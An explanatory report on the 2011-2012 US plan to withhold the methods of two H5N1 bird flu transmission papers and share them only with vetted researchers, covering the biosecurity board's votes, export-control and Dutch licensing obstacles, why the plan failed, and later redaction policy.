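# The 2012 plan to share the full H5N1 bird flu methods only with vetted researchers

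## What did the US government propose to do with the two bird flu papers?

On 20 December 2011 the United States government asked the journals Science and Nature to leave the methods and some of the data out of two papers on bird flu. Both papers described laboratory-altered influenza viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, and the government's biosecurity advisers feared that a reader could use the full text to make a biological weapon. Flu researchers and health officials had good uses for the same details, so the government said it would set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see them, but it never did. The advisers reversed their recommendation at the end of March 2012, and the journals published both papers in full that May and June.

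### The virus and the experiments

H5N1 is a type of influenza virus that spreads among birds and occasionally infects people, mostly those in close contact with sick poultry. The first known human outbreak, in 1997, infected 18 people and killed 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for US legislators. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 confirmed cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The death rate among these cases was 59%, far above that of the 1918 "Spanish flu", which killed some 50 million people. H5N1 had not caused a comparable disaster because it hardly ever spread from person to person.

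Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily between people. Some experts doubted it, since three other subtypes had caused every known flu pandemic and H5N1 had been infecting people for about fifteen years without starting one. The answer affected how much governments should spend on vaccines and how urgently they should stamp out outbreaks in poultry. In 2006 a panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, named the question a research priority. NIH then paid for several projects on it, including the two that led to the disputed papers.

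Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research, because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. But a virus that passes between ferrets may behave differently in people. The report of a February 2012 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, which appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), adds that the two groups had set out only to prove a principle and had not designed their experiments to measure how easily the altered viruses spread or how severe a disease they caused.

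Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam worked with a modified H5N1 virus and submitted its paper to Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other group, which made a hybrid of H5N1 and the virus behind the 2009 human pandemic and submitted its paper to Nature. Both viruses could spread between ferrets in separate cages. Kawaoka's hybrid did not kill the animals, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus looked worse, and he had described it ominously at a conference in Malta in September 2011. It had not killed the ferrets infected through the air, but this did not become clear to everyone involved until February 2012.

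### The board and its first review

The government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose experts advise it but cannot bind journals or scientists. The anthrax letters of 2001 had led Congress to ask the National Academies how to handle research that terrorists might exploit. The resulting panel proposed a standing national board, which became the NSABB, and its first members took their oath in June 2005. NIH, which had funded both bird flu studies, also managed the board.

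Much of biology could be used for good or harm, so the board defined a narrower class, called dual-use research of concern. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) repeats the definition: research whose results, on current understanding, others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The board held that scientists should still carry out most of this research and could communicate it responsibly.

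In its first months, the board reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which raised many of the same questions as the H5N1 papers. It unanimously advised publishing them in full. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the H5N1 affair, later said he had some regrets about that decision and wished the members had had more time to deliberate.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a Nature feature from May 2012, gives the fullest account of the review by the government's biosecurity advisory board. On 12 October 2011 couriers began delivering the two manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged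 hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended redacting the papers, so that the conclusions would be published without the methods and data needed to repeat the work. The board had never before advised anyone to hold back part of a paper.

The board's members explained their reasoning in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, an article in Science on 31 January 2012 that the National Academies reprinted. They put no number on the chance of an attack, and conceded that any estimate would depend on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on how well prepared the public was. But they judged that a pandemic of a virus as lethal as H5N1 could be worse than that of 1918, and that this risk outweighed the benefit of publishing the full text. They thought most of the benefit came from the finding that H5N1 could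 adapt to spread between mammals, which gave governments reason to prepare, and a redacted paper would still report that finding. According to Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the board also worried that full publication would draw more laboratories into work on these viruses and so make an accidental escape more likely.

Scientists disagreed about how hard the experiments would be to repeat. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction as a slippery slope, but changed his mind when the data persuaded him that the work was too easy to copy. Fouchier told reporters that recreating his virus would take a large team of highly skilled people and special facilities. Yet in February he and his co-authors wrote that virologists could do similar experiments without seeing his methods, because all of them had already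 been published. The two statements are compatible, since a task can be routine for a good virology laboratory and out of reach for an amateur. Together they narrow the case for redaction to people in between, who have a competent laboratory but would not have found the way unaided. The board's members wrote of keeping the information from "some person, organization, or government", a broader group that includes such people.

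Keim thought the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear weapons had, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). He called the recommendation a request to postpone publication, which he hoped would give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow time for a wider debate. Neither he nor the government said how long the postponement should be.

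### The terms of the plan

The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, accepted the board's advice, and NIH announced it on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) is the closest thing to a public text of the plan, and it is fairly clear about what the journals should print. The papers would keep their general conclusions and add passages on the purpose of the research, its possible public health benefits and the precautions the laboratories had taken. The authors would remove the "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments", which in practice meant the experimental procedures and the specific mutations.

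The statement has only one sentence on access to the removed material. NIH wrote that the government "is working to establish a mechanism to allow secure access to the information" for "those with a legitimate need in order to achieve important public health goals". This is controlled access, in which withheld details are released only to approved people. NIH named no agency to run the system, gave no procedure for applying and set no date.

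It is harder to say how much of this the board itself had asked for, but it probably had the idea of restricted sharing from the start, without a design for it. NIH attributed the redaction to the board and the access system to the government. In its account of the first review, the Congressional Research Service quotes the board as strongly urging the government to develop "a practical and secure mechanism" for sharing sensitive information. But the quotation is cited to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the document in which the board reversed itself four months later, and it concerns "future cases", so it cannot show what the board wanted in November. Fouchier and colleagues, who had received the board's advice, provide better evidence. They wrote that it foresaw confidential sharing with parties that "need to know". According to the Nature feature, the board also recommended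 in November that approved scientists and health officials should get the data. In their January article, the board's members defended the redaction at length but set out no scheme for sharing.

Records that US senator Rand Paul (2026) released show that the government was still working out how to share the withheld details of the two papers hours before the announcement. On the evening of 19 December, Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board's office, sent her superiors a table of tasks under a subject line that began "help!". The first task was to set up a mechanism for "secure distribution" of the details. She marked it as immediate and listed NIH as the lead, with other health agencies, the State and Commerce departments and the security agencies also involved. Three offices had commented on a draft, and she expected to finish revising it the next day. The departments outside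 health had not yet discussed it, and she asked whether it was NIH's job to call them together. A separate entry covered a lasting system for any future research that might need restricting, and she put three question marks in its column for the lead agency.

A draft of the promised system existed, but there was no agreement on it across the government, and there was no older system to use instead. In 2007 the board had called for strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, but the government had largely not acted on the advice. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, later told a congressman that the government had not needed a system for restricting such results until the board gave this advice.

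Officials were also vague about who would qualify. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the research, told Sheridan and Santini (2011), in *Controversial 'bird flu' edits move ahead*, that any legitimate researcher could ask for the details: "If their credentials are appropriate they will have access to that information." In its November 2012 report, the board referred to people with "appropriate credentials and affiliations" who were ready to put the knowledge to good use. Neither description makes clear whether a vaccine company, a foreign health ministry, or a university virologist with no current public health task would qualify.

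Fouchier and colleagues proposed a broad group of recipients for the full methods. They wanted access for the public health services of every country where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, and listed sixteen countries and territories, including China, Egypt, Indonesia and Iran. They also included the reference laboratories of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, firms developing tests, vaccines and drugs, and laboratories studying how H5N1 adapts to new hosts. They argued that these last laboratories might otherwise create a dangerous variant without knowing it. In *Between Publishing and Perishing*, a 2012 analysis, Tu expected hundreds of scientists to be approved and noted that nobody had settled who would have the authority to approve them. A spokeswoman for Science had mentioned the WHO as a possible channel, but the 22 participants at the WHO's own meeting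 in mid-February were still asking which organisation should govern access, by what criteria, and whether recipients could keep the material confidential.

### What the journals and the authors agreed to

The government could only ask two editors and two research groups to agree to the plan, because the health department had no authority over publishers. An earlier attempt, in 2005, to persuade a journal not to publish a paper that raised security concerns had failed.

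Both editors made the access system a condition for redacting the papers. Bruce Alberts, the editor of Science, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a "written, transparent plan" for getting the omitted information to "all those responsible scientists who request it" for legitimate public health work. Philip Campbell of Nature said it was essential that researchers have the full details of any analysis of flu viruses, and that his journal was discussing how to arrange this within the board's scheme. Butler reported that the two journals had agreed in principle to redact on that condition. The NSABB likewise recorded that the editors would consider printing shortened papers "only if there were a way" to share the rest with the relevant researchers. Alberts was also asking for more than NIH had offered. He wanted a published plan and access for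 every responsible scientist who applied with a public health purpose, whereas NIH had left the government to decide whose need was legitimate.

The researchers complied without being persuaded. Albert Osterhaus, a senior member of the Rotterdam group, said the group had "grudgingly agreed", and by mid-December it had sent Science a shortened version. A spokesman for the University of Wisconsin said Kawaoka's side would work with Nature on a text that met the recommendations, but stressed that people who monitor flu around the world needed the information. In February Fouchier and colleagues wrote that they disagreed with the board but had respected its advice, and they reserved the right to change course if new research, an outbreak or political events called for it.

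The journals had been on track to print the shortened papers in March, according to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012), a news report of 17 February. When the board met again at the end of March and asked about the access system, officials said they were still looking for one.

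## Why could no system for sharing the full methods be built?

The US government had just over three months, from announcing the plan to the board's second meeting, to work out how to share the withheld methods. In that time no agency took on the job of running a system, nobody settled who should qualify for access, and the authors' agreement to hold back their methods exposed their work to export controls. Most of these problems could have been solved, but only with new rules or agreements between countries, which usually take far longer than three months.

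### The WHO consultation

The WHO took up the plan at its meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The participants came from 11 countries, according to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. The WHO had asked them to set aside the wider debate about such research and look for practical solutions for these two cases.

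According to the WHO's report on the meeting, which the National Academies reprinted, the participants considered who would govern access to the omitted material and by what criteria. They also considered whether to keep it completely secret or share it with a limited audience that could give a public health reason for wanting it. If it was to be shared, they also had to work out how to send it securely.

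Some participants pointed out that there was no practical way to limit access. The people who needed the details worked in many countries and many kinds of institution, and the group saw no way to reach them all and still keep the material confidential. Even a workable system might not have been worth having, because both teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what a redacted paper had left out.

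The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for the two papers, partly because public health agencies needed the findings urgently. They thought a system for sharing the full methods might be useful for future research, but that countries would first have to agree on security, access, governance and liability. The participants did not think anyone could arrange this in the very short term.

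Some critics believed that choosing so many influenza virologists for the panel had decided the outcome in advance, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The Dutch MP Gerbrands made a similar complaint in a debate on 8 March 2012, objecting that the panel included the Rotterdam researchers and few if any security experts (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). The complaint gives some reason to doubt the panel's preference for full publication, since virologists had a professional interest in it. It gives less reason to doubt the finding that no working system existed, because US officials told their own advisory board much the same in March.

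### How agreeing to secrecy brought in export controls

Many governments restrict exports of equipment and technical information that could help someone build weapons. The US Commerce Department's list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technology. Anyone who breaks the rules risks a fine or prison.

Basic research is normally free of these controls under the fundamental research exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service, the work qualifies only if it is of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and if nobody reviews it before publication except to protect patents or commercial secrets. The exemption therefore depends on openness, however dangerous the results are. In *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo*, an April 2012 report by the US radio network NPR, Alice Gast, who had co-chaired a panel on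 export controls and science, said the exemption holds "as long as you are freely and openly sharing the results".

Both bird flu teams had reluctantly agreed to limit who could see their methods. According to NPR, they lost the exemption by doing so and could no longer share the details freely with colleagues overseas. Under US rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the country is a "deemed export" and may also need a licence.

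Suppose a laboratory in Wisconsin wanted to share the full methods with a public health laboratory in Indonesia, one of the countries on Fouchier's list of proposed recipients. If a journal published the full paper, the Indonesian laboratory could read the methods there, and nobody would need a licence.

If the journal printed a redacted paper and the Wisconsin laboratory sent the methods separately, the exemption would no longer apply. Emailing the methods to a laboratory in Indonesia would be an export, and the Wisconsin laboratory might have to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence first. It might need another licence before showing the methods to an Indonesian researcher on its own staff. If the Indonesian laboratory then passed them to colleagues in Vietnam, US rules could cover that transfer too. But an American colleague in Wisconsin could read them without a licence, because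 exchanges between US citizens inside the country are not exports.

If the government classified the methods, only people with a security clearance could see them, which would shut out the Indonesian laboratory and probably many of the scientists in Wisconsin. With narrow exceptions for nuclear weapons and patents, the government can also classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and it cannot classify basic research with no clear link to national security. Ron Atlas, who co-wrote an influential 2004 report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States could not classify foreign research at all.

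Publishing the methods to the whole world was therefore legally simpler than sending them to one approved laboratory. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, two lawyers who advised the National Academies for the 2017 report, explained more generally that a researcher can free unclassified and otherwise unrestricted work from Commerce Department controls by releasing it to the public, however sensitive it is.

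Governments did grant licences for small groups. The Dutch issued one so that experts at the WHO meeting could see Fouchier's work under strict conditions, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Before the US board's March meeting, the foreign experts needed licences from both the US and Dutch governments to read the revised papers. They read paper copies and gave them back. That was enough for a meeting, but a laboratory checking new virus samples against the mutations would have had to keep the details and use them for years, and the plan would have had to reach many more people.

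It is less clear how much export law influenced the US decision to give up. Officials told the board in March that they were still looking for a system, but Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, came away believing, as he told NPR, that "various legal and security impediments" had made selective sharing impossible. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he also told Nature that nobody had found a practical way to share the data selectively, and that export controls might have restricted distribution anyway. The board itself mentioned "complex questions", many of them legal, but did not list them. Officials did know about the export problem, because the government's new policy on dual-use research, issued that same week, has a footnote on it.

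### The Dutch licence dispute

A US access system could not have shared Fouchier's methods on American authority alone, because the Netherlands also claimed control over them. Dutch officials saw an export licence as "the only instrument available", according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a talk by the Dutch biosecurity researcher van der Bruggen (2015). They relied on a 2009 EU regulation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015).

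On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister, Schippers, told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a permit. Two days later the newspaper Volkskrant reported that Henk Bleker, the state secretary for agriculture and foreign trade, thought he could stop publication by refusing one.

European rules also exempt basic research, but they define it by its purpose. Under the definition used by the Australia Group, through which the Netherlands and other countries coordinate their export controls, scientists must be working mainly to gain new knowledge, without a specific practical aim. Fouchier said that his work qualified. In an interview for The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, Van der Bruggen said this was inconsistent, because Fouchier had at other times presented the research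 as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Anyone who wanted to share the details faced the same difficulty, because arguing that they were useful for public health weakened the claim that the work was basic research.

The difference between the tests may also explain why the Dutch controls outlasted the American ones. Once the US board approved full publication, it no longer wanted Fouchier to hold anything back, but its approval did not change the purpose of his research. In early April he still could not discuss the details at a conference in London, and he had not sent his revised paper to Science. He told NPR that the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish the paper once he submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this.

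Fouchier considered submitting the paper without a permit. He might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for doing so, according to The Trench. On 23 April he attended a government meeting in The Hague, and the next day his team applied for the permit, though it still disputed that it needed one. In NPR's *Bird Flu Scientist Has Applied For Permit To Export Research*, he called this a compromise and said that "nobody will end up in jail". Bleker granted the permit within days, CIDRAP News reported on 27 April in *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

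Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to overturn the licence requirement. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. Its arguments drew on a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The ruling meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

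Erasmus appealed, and in 2015 an Amsterdam court annulled the judgment. Van der Bruggen dates the ruling to 22 June and The Trench to 15 July. The appeal judges held that Erasmus had no case, since it had already received the licence, and that the lower court should not have ruled on the matter. They did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

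In October 2015 the Dutch government told parliament that the export control system remained intact after the annulment and that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2015). Van der Bruggen thought a scientist who wanted a court to settle the principle would have to sue before applying for a licence. He also thought an article in a Dutch journal, or perhaps any EU journal, might not formally need a licence, although it would reach the rest of the world online almost at once.

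### Other obstacles that officials and advisers named in 2012

Influenza research depends on virus samples from the countries where outbreaks occur. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which the WHO's member states adopted in May 2011, those countries share their viruses and receive some of the benefits. The agreement took years of difficult negotiation. Indonesia and other countries had complained that they got too little for their cooperation.

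Ten days after the US announcement, the WHO declared that the H5N1 research "must not undermine" the framework. Its statement did not mention redaction. It asked scientists to collaborate with colleagues in the countries that supplied the viruses and to give them credit, and it accepted that both teams had received their samples before negotiations on the framework began. In March, members of the US board raised the concern that other countries would accuse the United States of suppressing useful health information. A year later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that some countries might consider restricted results contrary to the framework and become less willing to share viruses. These were predictions, but a fall in virus sharing would have harmed the surveillance that the access system was supposed to help.

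Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them and that, within the US government, "no agency was willing to take it on". The health department eventually rejected controlled access as infeasible for the two papers.

### Problems that analysts added later

The WHO participants had already asked who should qualify for access. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service also asked what would happen to someone who passed the details on. Export law penalized unlicensed transfers to foreigners, but it did not stop one American from telling another. The government would also have needed a rule for approved scientists who wanted to publish new research that built on the restricted methods. Scientists often discuss unpublished work at seminars and conferences, so some of the information might have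 spread before anyone decided to restrict it.

Philip Campbell of Nature raised similar questions before the National Academies committee in 2016, asking who would hold the data and how a university or public health laboratory could keep them confidential. In 2012, his journal had adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

The committee's 2017 report also describes a gap in US policy that dates from the Cold War. In 1982 an expert panel studied whether the Soviet Union was gaining military advantage from open American research. The panel concluded that most university research should stay open, but that controls short of classification might be appropriate in a small "gray area". President Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, made no provision for this area. It keeps federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible, and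 where national security requires control, the government must classify the results.

The H5N1 plan would have restricted research without classifying it. NSDD-189 did not rule this out, since authors and journals could choose to withhold material. Imperiale and David Relman, another member of the 2012 board, later argued that some biology falls between open and classified research and may need restrictions. Imposing them would require the government to revise the directive or Congress to pass a law. The official category "controlled unclassified information" had existed since 2008, but Imperiale and Relman considered it inadequate because it was unclear who would authorise and manage its use.

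Freedom-of-information law posed a problem for any system run by a federal agency. An agency must release the records it holds to anyone who requests them, even if the government does not own them, unless they are classified or another exemption applies. A journalist might therefore have been able to obtain the full methods from a government database. The agency could have avoided this by leaving the methods with the researchers, because it does not have to obtain records it does not hold. But it would then have had to rely on the researchers to send them out. Congress could also have passed a law to protect such records, as it had done for some unclassified information about nuclear facilities.

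The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome the practical difficulties. It suggested as a possible model the government's system for clearing scientists to handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. Under a 2002 law, these scientists must register and go through background checks. According to figures published by the National Academies, about 10,000 people worked with select agents between 2004 and 2010, and laboratories reported no thefts and lost one shipment out of 3,412. A similar register could have been used to decide who could read the H5N1 methods, and approved readers could have logged in to a secure website run by the government or a publisher.

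This example shows that the US government can vet thousands of scientists and that many will accept vetting to do their work. But the register was designed for physical samples, which a laboratory can lock up and count, whereas a reader can copy a page of methods without anyone noticing. The select agent rules did not cover sharing research results. Many of the intended readers also worked abroad, where background checks would have been harder for US officials to carry out and even an approved scientist might have needed an export licence.

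## Did the plan's failure cause the papers to be published in full?

The plan's failure was probably one of two main causes of full publication. The editors of Science and Nature had agreed to redact the papers only if approved researchers could get the missing details, so redaction was unlikely without an access system. The biosecurity board then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. New information about the viruses helps explain why most members chose to publish, but it is unclear how many would still have preferred redaction if it had been possible.

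### The votes in March 2012

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 to review revised versions of both papers. Its members questioned the authors and heard from flu researchers, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. In November they had unanimously opposed full publication, according to *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim, 2012), a statement to a US Senate committee by the board's acting chair. This time the 18 voting members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had clarified some scientific points.

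The NSABB's members disagreed about whether someone could soon use Fouchier's results to cause harm. According to the board, the majority thought the data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority added that the paper should not include further information that would let someone make such a virus.

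The minority thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term. In their view, the altered virus spread between ferrets and appeared as dangerous as its parent strain, which was often fatal in people. The majority seem to have given more weight to the fact that the ferrets infected through the air survived. Alberts said the virus had killed only ferrets given extremely high doses directly into the windpipe, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012).

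They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals and people and decide which vaccines to stockpile, though they wanted more research to confirm this. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

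### New information or no other choice?

The government attributed the decision to new evidence. On 19 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. He said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) that the revised papers would help flu surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. He listed the new evidence as the authors' clarifications, the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the virus's spread and security information. He did not mention the missing access system, although he said that the health secretary had taken US law and international obligations into account.

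Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center presented the security information in a classified briefing. Keim could not give the details, but said many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse and that withholding the papers was likely to have undesirable political consequences.

Several board members instead pointed to the lack of an access system. Imperiale implied to NPR that the only choices left were full publication or none. Berns told Holtcamp much the same, though Holtcamp also reports that the board had come to see the research as less dangerous. Imperiale, Keim and four other current or former members later wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues, 2013) that the board learned before it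 voted that export controls and other factors "required that all or none" of the methods and results be published.

The government had asked the board whether the authors should communicate the information "and if so, to what extent", so the board was formally free to recommend redaction. But Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, a Nature news report from April 2012, also says that officials had in effect ruled out redaction.

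The two explanations overlap, because the plan's failure contributed to the political risk that the members weighed. The majority worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding useful health information. A working access system would have let the government keep the methods out of the journals and still send them to health officials in Indonesia or Vietnam, but without one, redaction would have denied those officials the details altogether.

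The split vote is evidence that the lack of a middle option did not force anyone to support publication. Six members voted against Fouchier's paper even though that could have meant publishing nothing. The other twelve must have preferred full publication to none, which is easier to understand given the news that the virus was less lethal than they had feared. But some of them might have preferred redaction to either. Keim said the members who voted to publish "were clearly still troubled by this research". If an access system had existed, and four of the twelve had joined the six dissenters in supporting redaction, redaction would have won 10 to 8.

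The unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper is harder to attribute to new information. The six dissenters considered it less dangerous than Fouchier's because Kawaoka had used less virulent strains. But he had used them from the start, and the board had still wanted his paper redacted in November. The new field data may have changed some members' minds. Others may have thought the paper was dangerous enough to redact but not to suppress.

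The board's report records no vote on redacting the revised papers, so it is unknown how many members would have chosen that option. Even if a majority had, the journals might not have acted differently, because their condition for redacting the papers had still not been met. Nature had already called for full publication after a safety review, CIDRAP News reported following the February WHO meeting in *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review*.

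### Was the meeting biased towards publication?

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent Amy Patterson at NIH a six-page letter, which someone leaked to the press. He wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not alleging a sinister motive, but he saw a bias towards finding a way "to get out of this difficult situation". The Senate committee's chairman read those words out at the April hearing (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Biological Security* (2012)).

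CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives Osterholm's complaints, though he directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and had an interest in the decision. He also said that nobody from front-line H5N1 surveillance had spoken, although the supposed benefit to surveillance was a main argument for publishing. He called the classified briefing "useless", partly because it had not covered irresponsible scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. He warned that the same dispute would soon recur, since Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation that was not in his paper.

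Patterson replied on 25 April that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", as CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. She pointed out that a WHO official and a US agriculture official had represented surveillance work, and that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful". She also wrote that the board consisted of impartial experts. Osterholm said he had recommended outside experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him.

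Patterson's reply weakens the charge that officials hid the case against publication, because Osterholm presented some of that case at the meeting. It does less to answer the worry about conflicts of interest, because NIH both funded the studies and managed the board. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission. She argued in *H5N1* (Ehrlich 2014) that an agency that pays for research has a stake in seeing it published and should have only a limited part in such discussions. Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, was a non-voting member of the board at the March meeting.

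### Publication and the policies that followed

Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted its permit.

Both the majority and the minority of the board said there was still a critical need for controlled access, a way to share sensitive results with selected people. The majority expected scientists to produce findings "in the very near future" that would be too dangerous to publish widely but useful to some researchers and health officials. They wanted the government to have a system ready by then. Patterson told Osterholm that the government was still working on one.

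The two journals drew different lessons from the plan's failure. Nature announced its policy against redaction when it published Kawaoka's paper. The next day, the All That Matters blog post *High-risk research can't be kept secret forever* (2012) welcomed the policy, arguing that neither redaction nor limited circulation could work. Science still wanted a way to restrict some results. In his introduction to its June issue, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Science* (2012), Alberts wrote that the world still lacked an international system for giving people "with a need to know" information too sensitive to publish.

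The government concentrated on catching risky research earlier. During the March meeting it released a policy covering federally funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Agencies had to look for projects that might, for example, make one of these agents spread more easily, and then agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks. Patterson (2012) explained in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a June presentation to research universities, that such a plan could set how, and possibly how widely, researchers communicated their results. If the plan did not reduce the risks enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, or it could classify the research or withdraw its funding.

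The White House science office told the National Academies that by 2017 no agency had reported using voluntary redaction under this policy. Those reports cover only projects under the policy, so they do not rule out redaction by researchers acting on their own. The government had also narrowed the board's role in April 2012, when a new charter removed its power to review and give guidance on specific experiments.

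In February 2013 the health department added a stricter test for proposals to make H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. One condition for funding was that the department expected the researchers to share the results broadly. A project whose methods would need to stay restricted could therefore fail the test before it began. This avoided the need for an access system in some cases, but did not help with dangerous results that nobody had expected or with research that the department did not fund.

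### The botulinum toxin case

In October 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers about an apparently new botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and in the team's tests the available antitoxins did not work against this one. The team proposed withholding the sequence until an antitoxin was ready, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

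Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision and took it as evidence that redaction was feasible for willing authors and journals. They also asked who would be allowed to see the sequence and when the restriction would end. They knew of no formal review by export-control agencies, so the case did not settle whether such an arrangement was legal.

Even specialists could not get the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that Arnon refused requests from other botulinum researchers, although the journal's editors had expected him to share his data and the bacterial strain. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. When he asked for it, Arnon told him to search online for Iran and botulinum toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency,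 first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

Federal officials had not asked for this secrecy, though the California department at first told reporters that they had. It later withdrew the statement. Arnon also worried that someone could obtain the sequence through California's public records law. He told the journal's editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and had kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

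The danger proved smaller than it had seemed once other laboratories had the strain. In June 2015, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, which was a hybrid of two known types. The lead researcher suggested that the California team might have used a less potent antitoxin, CIDRAP News reported. Food and Drug Administration scientists had already published the sequence in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's early results.

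*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concluded that too much caution about dangerous information can make it harder to assess the danger. Keim still thought the journal had been right to redact the papers, but he objected that nobody had shared the sequence confidentially. He suggested using the agreements under which laboratories already exchange biological materials, or giving the data to a neutral third party. He also proposed a fixed release date, so that researchers could not use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

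The United States does not appear to have built the general access system that the board asked for in 2012. Casadevall told NPR in 2014 that there was still no agreed way to get restricted findings to the scientists who needed them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) lists ten measures adopted between 2012 and 2024, none of them a controlled-access system. The list covers the oversight of research on potential pandemic pathogens, so it might miss a system set up for other purposes. In 2025, a paper in Science did come with controlled access to its sensitive data, but a non-profit organisation managed the requests.

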